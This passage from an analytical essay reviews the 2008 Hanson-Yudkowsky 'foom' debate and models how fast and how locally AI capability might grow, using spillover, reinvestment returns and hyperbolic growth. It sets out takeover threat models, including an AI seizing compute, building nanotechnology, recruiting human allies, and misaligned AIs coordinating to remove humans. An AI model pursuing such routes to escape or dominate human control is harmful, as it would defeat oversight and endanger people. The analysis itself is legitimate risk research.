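# Do multipolar AI risk scenarios concede the case against local foom?

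## The 2008 debate and the separate claims in it

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single artificial intelligence project could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely and called it "foom". Hanson thought it very unlikely and expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, with many firms and systems advancing more or less together.

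Many later accounts of AI catastrophe contain no foom. They are multipolar scenarios, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can overrule the rest. These scenarios combine something close to Hanson's view of how AI arrives with something close to Yudkowsky's view of how it ends. A reader who knows the 2008 debate may suspect that the pessimists lost the argument but kept their conclusion. Whether that is fair depends on what the argument was, and it included more separate claims than the word "foom" suggests.

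### Who argued, and where

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he argued mostly from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky had a practical stake in the question. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, the institute said on its website in 2006 that it was seeking funds to build a self-improving AI.

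Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, for about a month from 12 November 2008, in long posts and in the comments. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. The two held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. In 2013 MIRI published the exchange as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's reference page on the debate.

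Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky began by setting out a complete argument for the other to attack. Hanson got tired of waiting and wrote a summary of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky replied by framing his thesis differently, and apologised for having been rushed. When he later summarised Hanson, he warned that he might be criticising a straw man. He did not publish a plain list of his own positions until 11 December, and he left out his reasons. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, based on a rereading of the debate, concludes that the positions people now remember differ somewhat from the ones the two men held.

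### Two pictures of the future

Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for improving other tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with a few big ideas does not get far ahead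 of everyone else. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting, because Engelbart's team improved its tools while the brains of its members stayed as they were. An AI that did the research to improve its own design would then be better at that research, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out or run away, with very little room between the two. A commenter named Phil objected that someone who admits he cannot model the curve of an AI's improvement should not rule out a rise that takes six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can be unable to predict an asteroid's path and still know that it has to pass through a small keyhole to hit the Earth. He thought a rise at a pace comfortable for humans would require hitting a similarly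 narrow target.

In a post of 1 December, Yudkowsky defined foom as "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. He thought these would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines molecule by molecule. The AI might start on this by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

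Hanson thought the first machine minds were more likely to be ems (brain emulations), which are scanned human brains that run as software, than hand-written AI. He estimated from trend projections that ems were two to six decades off. Once they existed, he expected the cost of labour to fall steeply and the world economy, which now doubles roughly every sixteen years, to double every month or perhaps every week. Growth would then be about 190 to 830 times faster, in line with his remark that history gives us reason to watch for a speed-up of two or three orders of magnitude.

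He treated hand-written AI similarly. He imagined a large community of developers with paying customers, common technical standards and a shared stock of "content", his term for accumulated knowledge and skills as opposed to the architecture that uses them. He thought the AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others". Yudkowsky called this a collective foom, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, no single AI can do all the work of improvement, and the benefits spread through a worldwide network of suppliers and partners that still includes humans.

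It is easy to lose sight of how much the two agreed on. Hanson drew up a list on 18 November. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement, as he saw it, was over the chance that a single hand-written system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10. (The guess was safe enough: two weeks later Yudkowsky called foom "likely".)

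Many outsiders saw both men as extremists. When the e-book appeared, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson on Econlib (2013) that any superintelligence would come gradually and from many places, but he was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all. He pointed out that clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence do not seem to become cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. This objection applies to Hanson's predicted future as much as to Yudkowsky's.

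### The six claims

Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster, unless somebody takes extraordinary care to prevent it, comes apart into six claims:

1. AI will far exceed human ability.
2. The rise from roughly human ability to far above it will be fast.
3. The rise will happen inside one project.
4. That project, or its AI, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world.
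5. The AI's goals will not be ours by default.
6. There will be no second try.

Claims 2 and 3 together support claim 4. A project that grows in weeks, while its rivals and governments move at their usual speed, ends up with the lead that claim 4 describes. Yudkowsky spoke of a "decisive first-mover advantage" and of winner-take-all technology, meaning technology that tends to give some local party the option of becoming a singleton. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, with no effective rival.

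Claim 5 concerns whether an AI that could take over would do so. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the wrong goals would readily take everything, for a payoff of, say, 1,000, rather than trade with humanity for a payoff of 10. An AI with the right goals could have the same power and harm nobody, but he expected the wrong goals by default. Researchers with a shallow understanding of their own system would build an AI that rewrote itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it became clever enough to protect them, and after that nobody could correct it, which is the basis for claim 6. In his view, serious researchers differed from others in how well they understood that a single misstep could be fatal.

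Hanson objected to some of these claims more than others. On 30 November he wrote that the hardest part to accept was the growth rate, something like a doubling every hour, because it would leave other teams no time to react. A week later he wrote that the real sticking point was locality, meaning how far the gains stay inside one project instead of spreading through the wider economy. Both objections reflect his disbelief that one project could grow so much faster than everything around it. He did not object to rapid growth itself, since he forecast an economy that doubles every month. He therefore attacked claim 3 directly, and claim 4 with it, while he accepted claim 2 in the sense of "very fast by historical standards" and rejected it in the sense of "weeks or hours".

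Hanson barely touched claim 1, except to doubt that one number for "smarts" could sum up the abilities of very different AIs. On claim 5, he asked why AIs that nobody had designed to be friendly would be thoroughly selfish, and whether an AI's makers could slow it down near human level to find out what it wanted. But his main answer hardly depended on what AIs want. People with conflicting values live together under property rights and law. Ems and AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and trying to exterminate humans would put those institutions at risk. He also argued that developers, like owners of pit bulls, should have to show that they could pay for any damage their creations did. Their insurers would then make them test for trouble and slow down where necessary. Mistakes in such a world would do damage, but someone would survive to pay for it, so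 Hanson never had to refute claim 6 separately.

Hanson also said he did not disagree that building a friendly AI first was the only reasonable strategy if one AI could rise that fast, beyond anyone's control, and nobody could stop others from trying to build one. On those assumptions, he said, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. This is good evidence that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about the claims in the middle of the list.

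Yudkowsky also argued that humans would be in danger even if he was wrong about claim 3. In early December 2008 he supposed that AIs would trade their improvements freely and that none would owe most of its progress to its own efforts. Humans would still not be "out of the woods", he argued, because nobody could install the improvements in a biological brain. Humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any new technology. A few days later he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than to argue that AIs as a group will not outrun us. If the AIs had no built-in regard for human life, he said, cutting the slow and unproductive humans out of the system would be a "trivial coordination problem". Hanson answered that it would be far from easy to coordinate on exterminating humans while preserving the institutions that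 kept peace among the AIs.

So Yudkowsky had already raised the possibility of a multipolar catastrophe in 2008. He gave it much less attention than foom and did not work out how the AIs would coordinate. Still, it is hard to argue that pessimists thought of it only after foom had become less popular.

### Four dimensions of a takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. Writers often sort takeoffs into "hard" and "soft", and the labels bundle several things together. The LessWrong wiki page *AI Takeoff*, for instance, defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local all at once. There are at least four separate things to ask about:

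- **Speed:** how much calendar time the takeoff lasts.
- **Continuity:** how big a step each new system is over the last one. A continuous takeoff has no sudden jump, though it can still be fast.
- **Locality:** how much of the gain stays inside one project.
- **Number of powers:** how many independent decision-makers remain at the end.

Hanson's economy, with a doubling time of one month, would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which would take some 190 years at today's pace. That is a very fast takeoff by any ordinary standard, but it involves no jump and need not be local. If a firm's suppliers, customers and rivals all grow at the same rate as the firm, its share of the world economy stays the same and it gets no closer to ruling anyone.

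A takeoff can also be local at a slower pace. In his list of 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a foom of one week, and that a foom of two years would still support it. Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of". By then they were arguing about whether outsiders would notice in time and could do anything about it, rather than about how long the takeoff would last.

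The number of powers is also a separate question from locality, because a world could arrive at a single power by treaty, without any project pulling ahead. Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military as a kind of singleton. His fallback, in case foom proved impossible, was for uploaded humans to set up a common constitution controlled by majority vote.

Keeping these claims separate matters even more because Yudkowsky's main opponent has changed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. "Gradualist" refers to speed and continuity, whereas Hanson's main complaint in 2008 was about locality. A writer can agree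 with the gradualists about continuity without having a settled opinion on whether one project will come to dominate.

### What would count as a concession

Someone who argues that a conclusion holds even if an opponent's claim is true has not conceded that claim. A defence lawyer can say that her client was not in the house, and that even if he was, he took nothing, without admitting that he was there. Yudkowsky likewise argued that humans are in danger even if AIs share their improvements. He had just given his reasons for thinking that AIs would find such sharing very hard, and he did not withdraw them. When he discussed a foom that takes two years, he was saying how much speed his argument needed, and he did not change his forecast.

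To show that someone conceded a point, we need evidence that he changed what he said about the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky both did this on smaller matters. In 2008 Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering common-sense facts by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate, reports that by 2011 he allowed that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. It also reports that Yudkowsky softened a little in 2011 on whether AI projects can use each other's algorithms, since chess programs had plainly gained from shared techniques, though he kept his general position.

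Whether a scenario counts as a concession also depends on who wrote it. Someone who never believed in a local foom concedes nothing by leaving it out, and cannot concede the argument on Yudkowsky's behalf.

In claims 3 and 4, people lose control because one AI gets far ahead of everybody and takes it from them. An author who leaves those claims out needs another explanation of how people would lose control of a world that still contains rival AIs, owners with competing interests, courts and police. The author would first have to answer Hanson's 2008 reply that the AIs would need those institutions too.

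## How one project could outgrow the rest of the world

Claims 3 and 4 both require one project to grow much faster than everyone else until it has passed them all. In 2013 Yudkowsky gave his most detailed argument that this could happen, and in 2014 Hanson explained why he still did not believe it. Both accepted that machines might improve quickly, but they disagreed about what would keep the rest of the world from improving just as quickly.

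### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed us at all such activities could therefore design better machines than we can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much an AI gains from each round of putting its thinking into better algorithms or more computing power.

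Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron sets free by splitting atoms is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. A pile with the same k from its immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone would have doubled ten times a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple case in which both the size of the return and the wait for it matter, not as evidence about AI.

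Yudkowsky then described three possible futures. With k well below 1, each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort, so that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one, and the process fizzles out. With k slightly above 1, AI grows the way the world economy does, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. He attributed this view to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed it. With k far above 1 and quick reinvestment, the result is foom. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

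Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k was the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years by much the same crude method: random mutation and recombination, without foresight. If each step up in intelligence had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed. In his rough figures, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million to become us. He admitted that three named fossils are weak evidence, but brain size, tools and traces of campfires also seem to show steady or accelerating progress. He also argued that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees would have had time to develop a simple language while our ancestors were still developing syntax.

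Perhaps selection for intelligence became stronger, so each gain took more selection to produce. Yudkowsky allowed for this, but he thought the mathematics of selection made it unlikely that returns had collapsed. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 94 percent chance of disappearing, and if it does spread, it takes about 875 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk much further, hardly any would have spread and the brain would have stopped improving.

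Natural selection produced brains without any help from earlier brains, whereas an AI could help design its successors. Yudkowsky argued that if steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains in intelligence, a mind that improved itself would do so faster and faster.

Hanson drew a different lesson from the same history. In 2014 he wrote that our mental equipment differs little from that of other primates, but that the difference was enough to let people pass on what they learned, which is how we outcompeted them. On his account, humans won because many people shared many small discoveries. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains could change his mind. Yudkowsky stressed that none of the genetic improvements reached the chimpanzees. These accounts are compatible,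 since humans shared plenty with one another and no genes with chimpanzees. The hard part is judging whether a leading AI project's advances would spread to its rivals, as discoveries spread between human tribes, or stay within the project, as the genetic improvements stayed among humans.

### Hanson's objection to the single project

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a project whose system reaches a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and goes on to match the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. He expected a single project to end up ahead of the others unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

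Hanson read the book and a few dozen reviews, and found that almost no reviewer shared his difficulty. He praised Bostrom's discussion of foom's consequences and possible policies, but complained that Bostrom listed some factors that might make foom more or less likely without ever arguing that we should expect it. Bostrom had assumed that his readers found it likely enough to be worth 300 pages.

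Hanson could not see how a small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, as it would have to do to overtake everyone else. People all over the world already innovate as well as they can and sell one another the results. Feedback alone does not give the project the advantage it needs, because if better software makes it easier to write still better software, that is nearly as true outside the project as inside. The project could keep its discoveries to itself, but then it would forgo the revenue it needs to grow.

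He also doubted that there is any one thing to discover. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does by combining many specialised modules. A good general innovator probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better one needs better versions of most of them. He thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first atom bombs or rockets could produce. In his time as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

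Suppose, he wrote, that someone in the year 1000 had known that "industry" was coming, and that it would be powerful and involve iron and coal. He might have imagined a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square while everybody bowed. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and sits in thousands of places. Hanson thought it was just as silly to expect one project to invent superintelligence. (He made a partial exception for ems. An em that almost works is of little use, so the first one that works could bring a sudden gain.)

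The analogy depends on the claim that no single improvement to a mind raises its ability at most tasks together. Hanson supports this claim with evidence from innovation in general. He told AI Impacts that most progress, whether in the speed of locomotives or in citations of academic papers, consists of many small steps with an occasional large one. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a large step, though no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He said he would revise his view if he saw big, isolated innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

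Yudkowsky had already argued that "the rest of the world" is a weaker competitor than it sounds. If one counts every synapse of seven billion people, humanity performs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second. But most people are not scientists, and few scientists work on problems that matter to a self-improving AI. Scientists also spend decades in school, need sleep, and can share their thoughts only by talking and writing. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to those problems. He also cited Garry Kasparov's chess victory over a large online team called The World as a sign that crowds combine their thinking badly, but he then weakened the example by adding a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game.

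But if one well-funded project can buy enough computing power to rival humanity's research, others can too. Yudkowsky still needs to explain why the first to do so would stay ahead.

Hanson later summarized what foom requires: the project must keep rivals from using its key innovation during the explosion, the system must manage enormous internal coordination problems, and it must be an agent with its own plans. The reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligence could build its own productive economy from scratch and would find the coordination easy. Hanson answered in the comments that the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has foomed, so its superintelligence cannot explain why nobody noticed and controlled its early growth. This seems to be a sound objection to the reply. Another commenter suggested that early growth could go unchecked even without superintelligence,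 because developers have no good measure of when a model becomes dangerous and nothing in place to stop its training if it did.

Ben Hoffman modeled Hanson's question mathematically in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Self-improvement produces a single winner only if it lets an AI progress faster than trading with everyone else would. Hoffman's AI needs hardware, which it has to buy, and algorithms, which it writes itself. In the simplest version of the model, its intelligence grows fastest if it divides its effort equally between improving its algorithms and earning money for hardware, so it still depends heavily on the outside economy. If projects also share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever doing so is profitable. But the leading project can gain a substantial advantage if projects keep their algorithms secret, even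 while it buys its hardware from others.

### How much faster it would have to grow

A billion-dollar budget is 1/100,000 of a $100 trillion world economy. Suppose a project starts with that share of the world's capability. To match everyone else combined, it must double about 16.6 times relative to them, since 2<sup>16.6</sup> is about 100,000. To do this in ten weeks, it must double every 4.2 days if the others don't grow, or every 3.7 days if they double every month, as in Hanson's forecast for an economy of ems.

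A longer deadline makes the task less extreme. Yudkowsky said his argument could allow two years, in which case the project would need one relative doubling every 44 days. Even a project that begins with 1 percent of the world's capability needs 6.6 doublings, or one every ten and a half days to finish in ten weeks.

Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed a similar calculation in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output.

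### Leads and spillover

Whether a fast-growing project gets away from its rivals also depends on spillover, the spread of its advances to them by publication, imitation, staff moves, theft or sale. A simple model shows how growth and spillover interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let L be the natural logarithm of the project's lead over its nearest rival, so that L = 0 when the two are level. Then

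dL/dt = d − cL

where d is the project's extra growth rate and c is the rate at which spillover closes the gap. The bigger the lead, the more there is to copy, so the lead grows until the two terms cancel. It settles at L = d/c.

Suppose d is 1 per year, which would multiply the lead by 2.7 every year if nothing leaked. With c = 2, the lead settles at a factor of 1.65, so the project ends up slightly ahead. With c = 0.1, it settles at a factor of about 22,000, which puts the project beyond reach even though it is no better at improving itself than in the first case.

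Getting beyond reach takes a long time, however. A project that starts level with its rivals is 1.5 times ahead after one year with strong spillover and 2.6 times ahead with weak spillover. Even with weak spillover, it is only about 560 times ahead after ten years. A foom that takes only weeks therefore needs a very large d. The ten-week project above would have a d of about 60 a year. Limiting its lead to 1.65 times would require a c of 120 a year, which means its rivals would have to close most of any gap within three days.

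Hanson's arguments bear on both terms. No project gets a large d if intelligence consists of thousands of modules and feedback helps everyone, and c is not small if innovators sell what they find. Yudkowsky also considered c when he asked why the country with the most knowledge does not pull ever further ahead of the others. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out.

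Yudkowsky listed three conditions that would make an AI takeoff extremely local. There would be few leading projects, they would publish little, and their systems would be too different to use each other's improvements. In an extremely global takeoff, the systems are alike and their makers earn more by selling innovations than by keeping them to themselves. He leaned towards the local case, chiefly because he expected the returns on reinvestment, d in the model, to be large enough to outweigh the other factors. But the progress of open-source chess programs, together with Hanson's arguments, had persuaded him that the global case was "not completely unthinkable". How large c has been among real AI projects is an empirical question.

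The model leaves out the number of rivals, among other important things. L measures only the lead over the nearest rival, and there may be many. A project eight times as capable as each of a thousand competitors still has less than 1 percent of the total capability.

The model also holds d constant, although a leader may grow faster because it leads. If each unit of L adds g to the leader's growth rate, the equation becomes dL/dt = d + (g − c)L. The lead still settles at a finite value if g is smaller than c, but it grows without limit if g is larger.

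Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, found both outcomes in a much more detailed model for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The model follows two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. Over thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some early leads faded and others compounded into extreme dominance. Self-improving AI was one way to reach dominance, but a leader could also get there by learning from wider use of its AI or by investing its profits in hardware that the follower could not match. The follower did best by acting while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that it works reliably, so it does not cover a leader that loses control of its own systems.

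### Why speed favours the leader

Speed and locality are separate, as the monthly-doubling economy showed, but speed affects locality because faster growth turns the same time lag into a larger gap in capability. Suppose a rival always stays exactly three months behind the leader. The leader is 1.19 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

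Growth may also speed up. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Real growth would hit physical limits before then, but until it did, the ratio between a leading project's size and that of a rival a fixed time behind it would keep rising.

| How capability grows | Lead from a three-month lag |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.19 times |
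| Doubling every month | 8 times |
| Hyperbolic, one year before the leader's limit | 1.25 times |
| Hyperbolic, one month before | 4 times |
| Hyperbolic, one week before | 14 times |

Economies could diverge in the same way. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models a country's output as Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is its starting output and k is a constant (unrelated to the k used for neutrons). Output grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero, which happens sooner when Y<sub>0</sub> is larger. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size, but under this equation the ratio between them grows without limit.

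Whether a lag would stay fixed is open to dispute. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaking, spying and ordinary diffusion happen at a human pace, so if China began to make progress a hundred times as fast as normal, its ideas would not start reaching the United States a hundred times as fast. In the simple model, d would rise a hundredfold while c stayed the same, and the logarithm of the lead would settle at a hundred times its old value.

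The argument is weaker where AI does the copying, because rivals with capable AI could examine a product, reproduce a method or search stolen files faster than people can. AI would do much less to speed up hiring away staff or building a factory. Hanson's argument depends on spillover keeping pace with growth, and Yudkowsky's on it falling behind, because in an economy that doubles every month even a short delay would leave rivals far behind.

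### When research speeds itself up

Whether growth becomes hyperbolic depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists describe this by how many times capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, a number usually called r. If doubling that total makes AI software four times as good, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show why r = 1 is the dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress. One AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AIs on the same machines. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the work triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles. The successive doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each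 doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the number of AIs reaches infinity after eight months.

Once AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, each doubling takes 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings take equally long, so growth is exponential. At r = 0.7 each takes 35 percent longer than the last, so if the first takes 30 days, the fifth takes about 100. At r = 3 each takes 63 percent as long as the last, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of about 19, 12, 7.5 and 4.7 days.

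Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that these estimates rest on flawed data and models.

If every laboratory has the same software and similar computers, a high r accelerates all of them together and gives none a lead. But a high r also makes small differences in timing matter more, so a project that fully automates its research a few months early could be far ahead by the time the others do the same. This is the best case for linking rapid self-improvement to a single winner, but it requires that the others cannot obtain the leader's systems in the meantime.

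### From a lead to control of the world

Even an enormous lead in AI research is not yet a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader still has to get past armies, governments and everyone who controls something it needs.

Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology, built up from custom proteins, would provide a shortcut. A project 90 percent of the way there has little advantage, but one that finishes gains a great deal at once. The technological gap would then be large enough for the leader to shut down a rival seven days behind. If such technology is possible and an AI can reach it without long experiments or large factories, most other obstacles shrink. Otherwise, the leader has to win by more ordinary means.

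Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared positions. A coalition of about the same size, with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could produce decades of military progress very quickly. But the coalition already had its aircraft, missiles and trained soldiers, while a project with better designs would still have to build the weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* presumes that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence, perhaps with drone swarms or decisive cyberweapons. Until it does, a project could be far ahead in research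 and still be unable to attack a nuclear power safely.

Members of the 2014 reading group argued over historical examples. One noted that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity, and that many local people joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered years later that an AI could find human allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a war. The first member also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atom bombs. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside it could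 easily have used the bombs to rule.

A country might also outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Forethought finds this plausible under demanding conditions. In its model, larger economies grow faster, but so do larger trading blocs. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded among themselves. It would first have to pass 50 percent of world output, perhaps by leading in AI, or form a bloc with its allies. It would then have to accept the losses from cutting back trade, since no country makes everything it needs to produce advanced chips.

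The leading country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and its own companies would undermine that effort. American firms with very capable AI would want to sell its services to, say, German manufacturers, who own factories and employ skilled workers. The AI would explain how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop this spread. Outgrowing the world would be harder for a single company, though Forethought calls even that "strikingly plausible".

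A company also needs electricity, chips and buildings in places where a government can tax it, nationalise it or send in the police, and foreign states can spy on it or sabotage it. One member of the reading group suggested that an AI might steal what it needed rather than earn it, and would only have to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that a team with a billion dollars and a thousandfold gain in productivity would still be smaller than those armies. He thought others were considerably more likely to take a successful firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with taking theirs. Like Bostrom, he thought that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if few people saw it coming. Without such a jump, he saw little that set AI apart from other technologies.

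## Whether advances spread between AI projects

Claim 3, that the rise will happen inside one project, is the easiest of the six to check before any takeoff begins, because AI developers already compete and outsiders can measure the gaps between them and see some of what passes between them. In the model of leads and spillover, a project's rivals become unable to catch up only if it grows much faster than they do or if few of its discoveries spread to them. In December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson each predicted how much would spread.

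### The 2008 predictions

Yudkowsky expected that what one AI learned would not spread to others. In his example, two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Everything they later learn about apples builds on these private concepts, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same source code. He thought different architectures would make this far worse, and nearly every project at the AI conferences he had attended seemed to have its own. He expected the same barriers to keep projects from trading code improvements. He allowed that one team might build many AIs on a common design so that they could share, and that a major general algorithm might be worth selling, though he noted that few algorithms had ever caught on widely.

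Hanson replied three days later that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then settles on one, as cars did after a period when some ran on steam. He thought AI designs varied so much because they were made by visionaries, who don't have to fit in with anyone. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards, and groups that shared their improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

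In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn scored the predictions about content and improvements in Hanson's favor. Some readers disagreed. One commented that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible". Another gave the point to Yudkowsky because laboratories mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything.

They were partly talking about different things. An advance can reach a rival as an idea or a design, as trained weights (the numbers a neural network learns), as outputs the rival trains on, or as a service the rival buys. Hanson's prediction was much more accurate for some of these than for others.

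### Ideas and designs

Designs have converged about as Hanson expected. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng 2026) lists eleven families of downloadable models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google. Eight are transformers of the same basic kind, and the other three wholly or partly use a variant that activates only some of the network for each word. Smaller refinements also recur, such as grouped-query attention, which saves memory in Meta's second and third LLaMA models and Alibaba's Qwen2. New variations come out quickly. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka 2026) compares ten architectures released in January and February alone.

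Yudkowsky argued that improvements would definitely not spread between AI projects if takeoff came in a world of "completely incommensurable architectures". Architectures have not turned out that way. The transformer arguably falls under his exception for major algorithms. But he also thought that AIs would need to understand AI theory before they could trade improvements, and that a takeoff would already have begun by then. Instead, human researchers traded improvements by reading one another's papers and code. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, a better transformer would help with speech and images as well as language.

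Data recipes spread between AI projects less easily than model architectures do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Data work is a large part of the know-how. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited eighteen people for work on data, more than it credited for the architecture.

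### Merging trained weights

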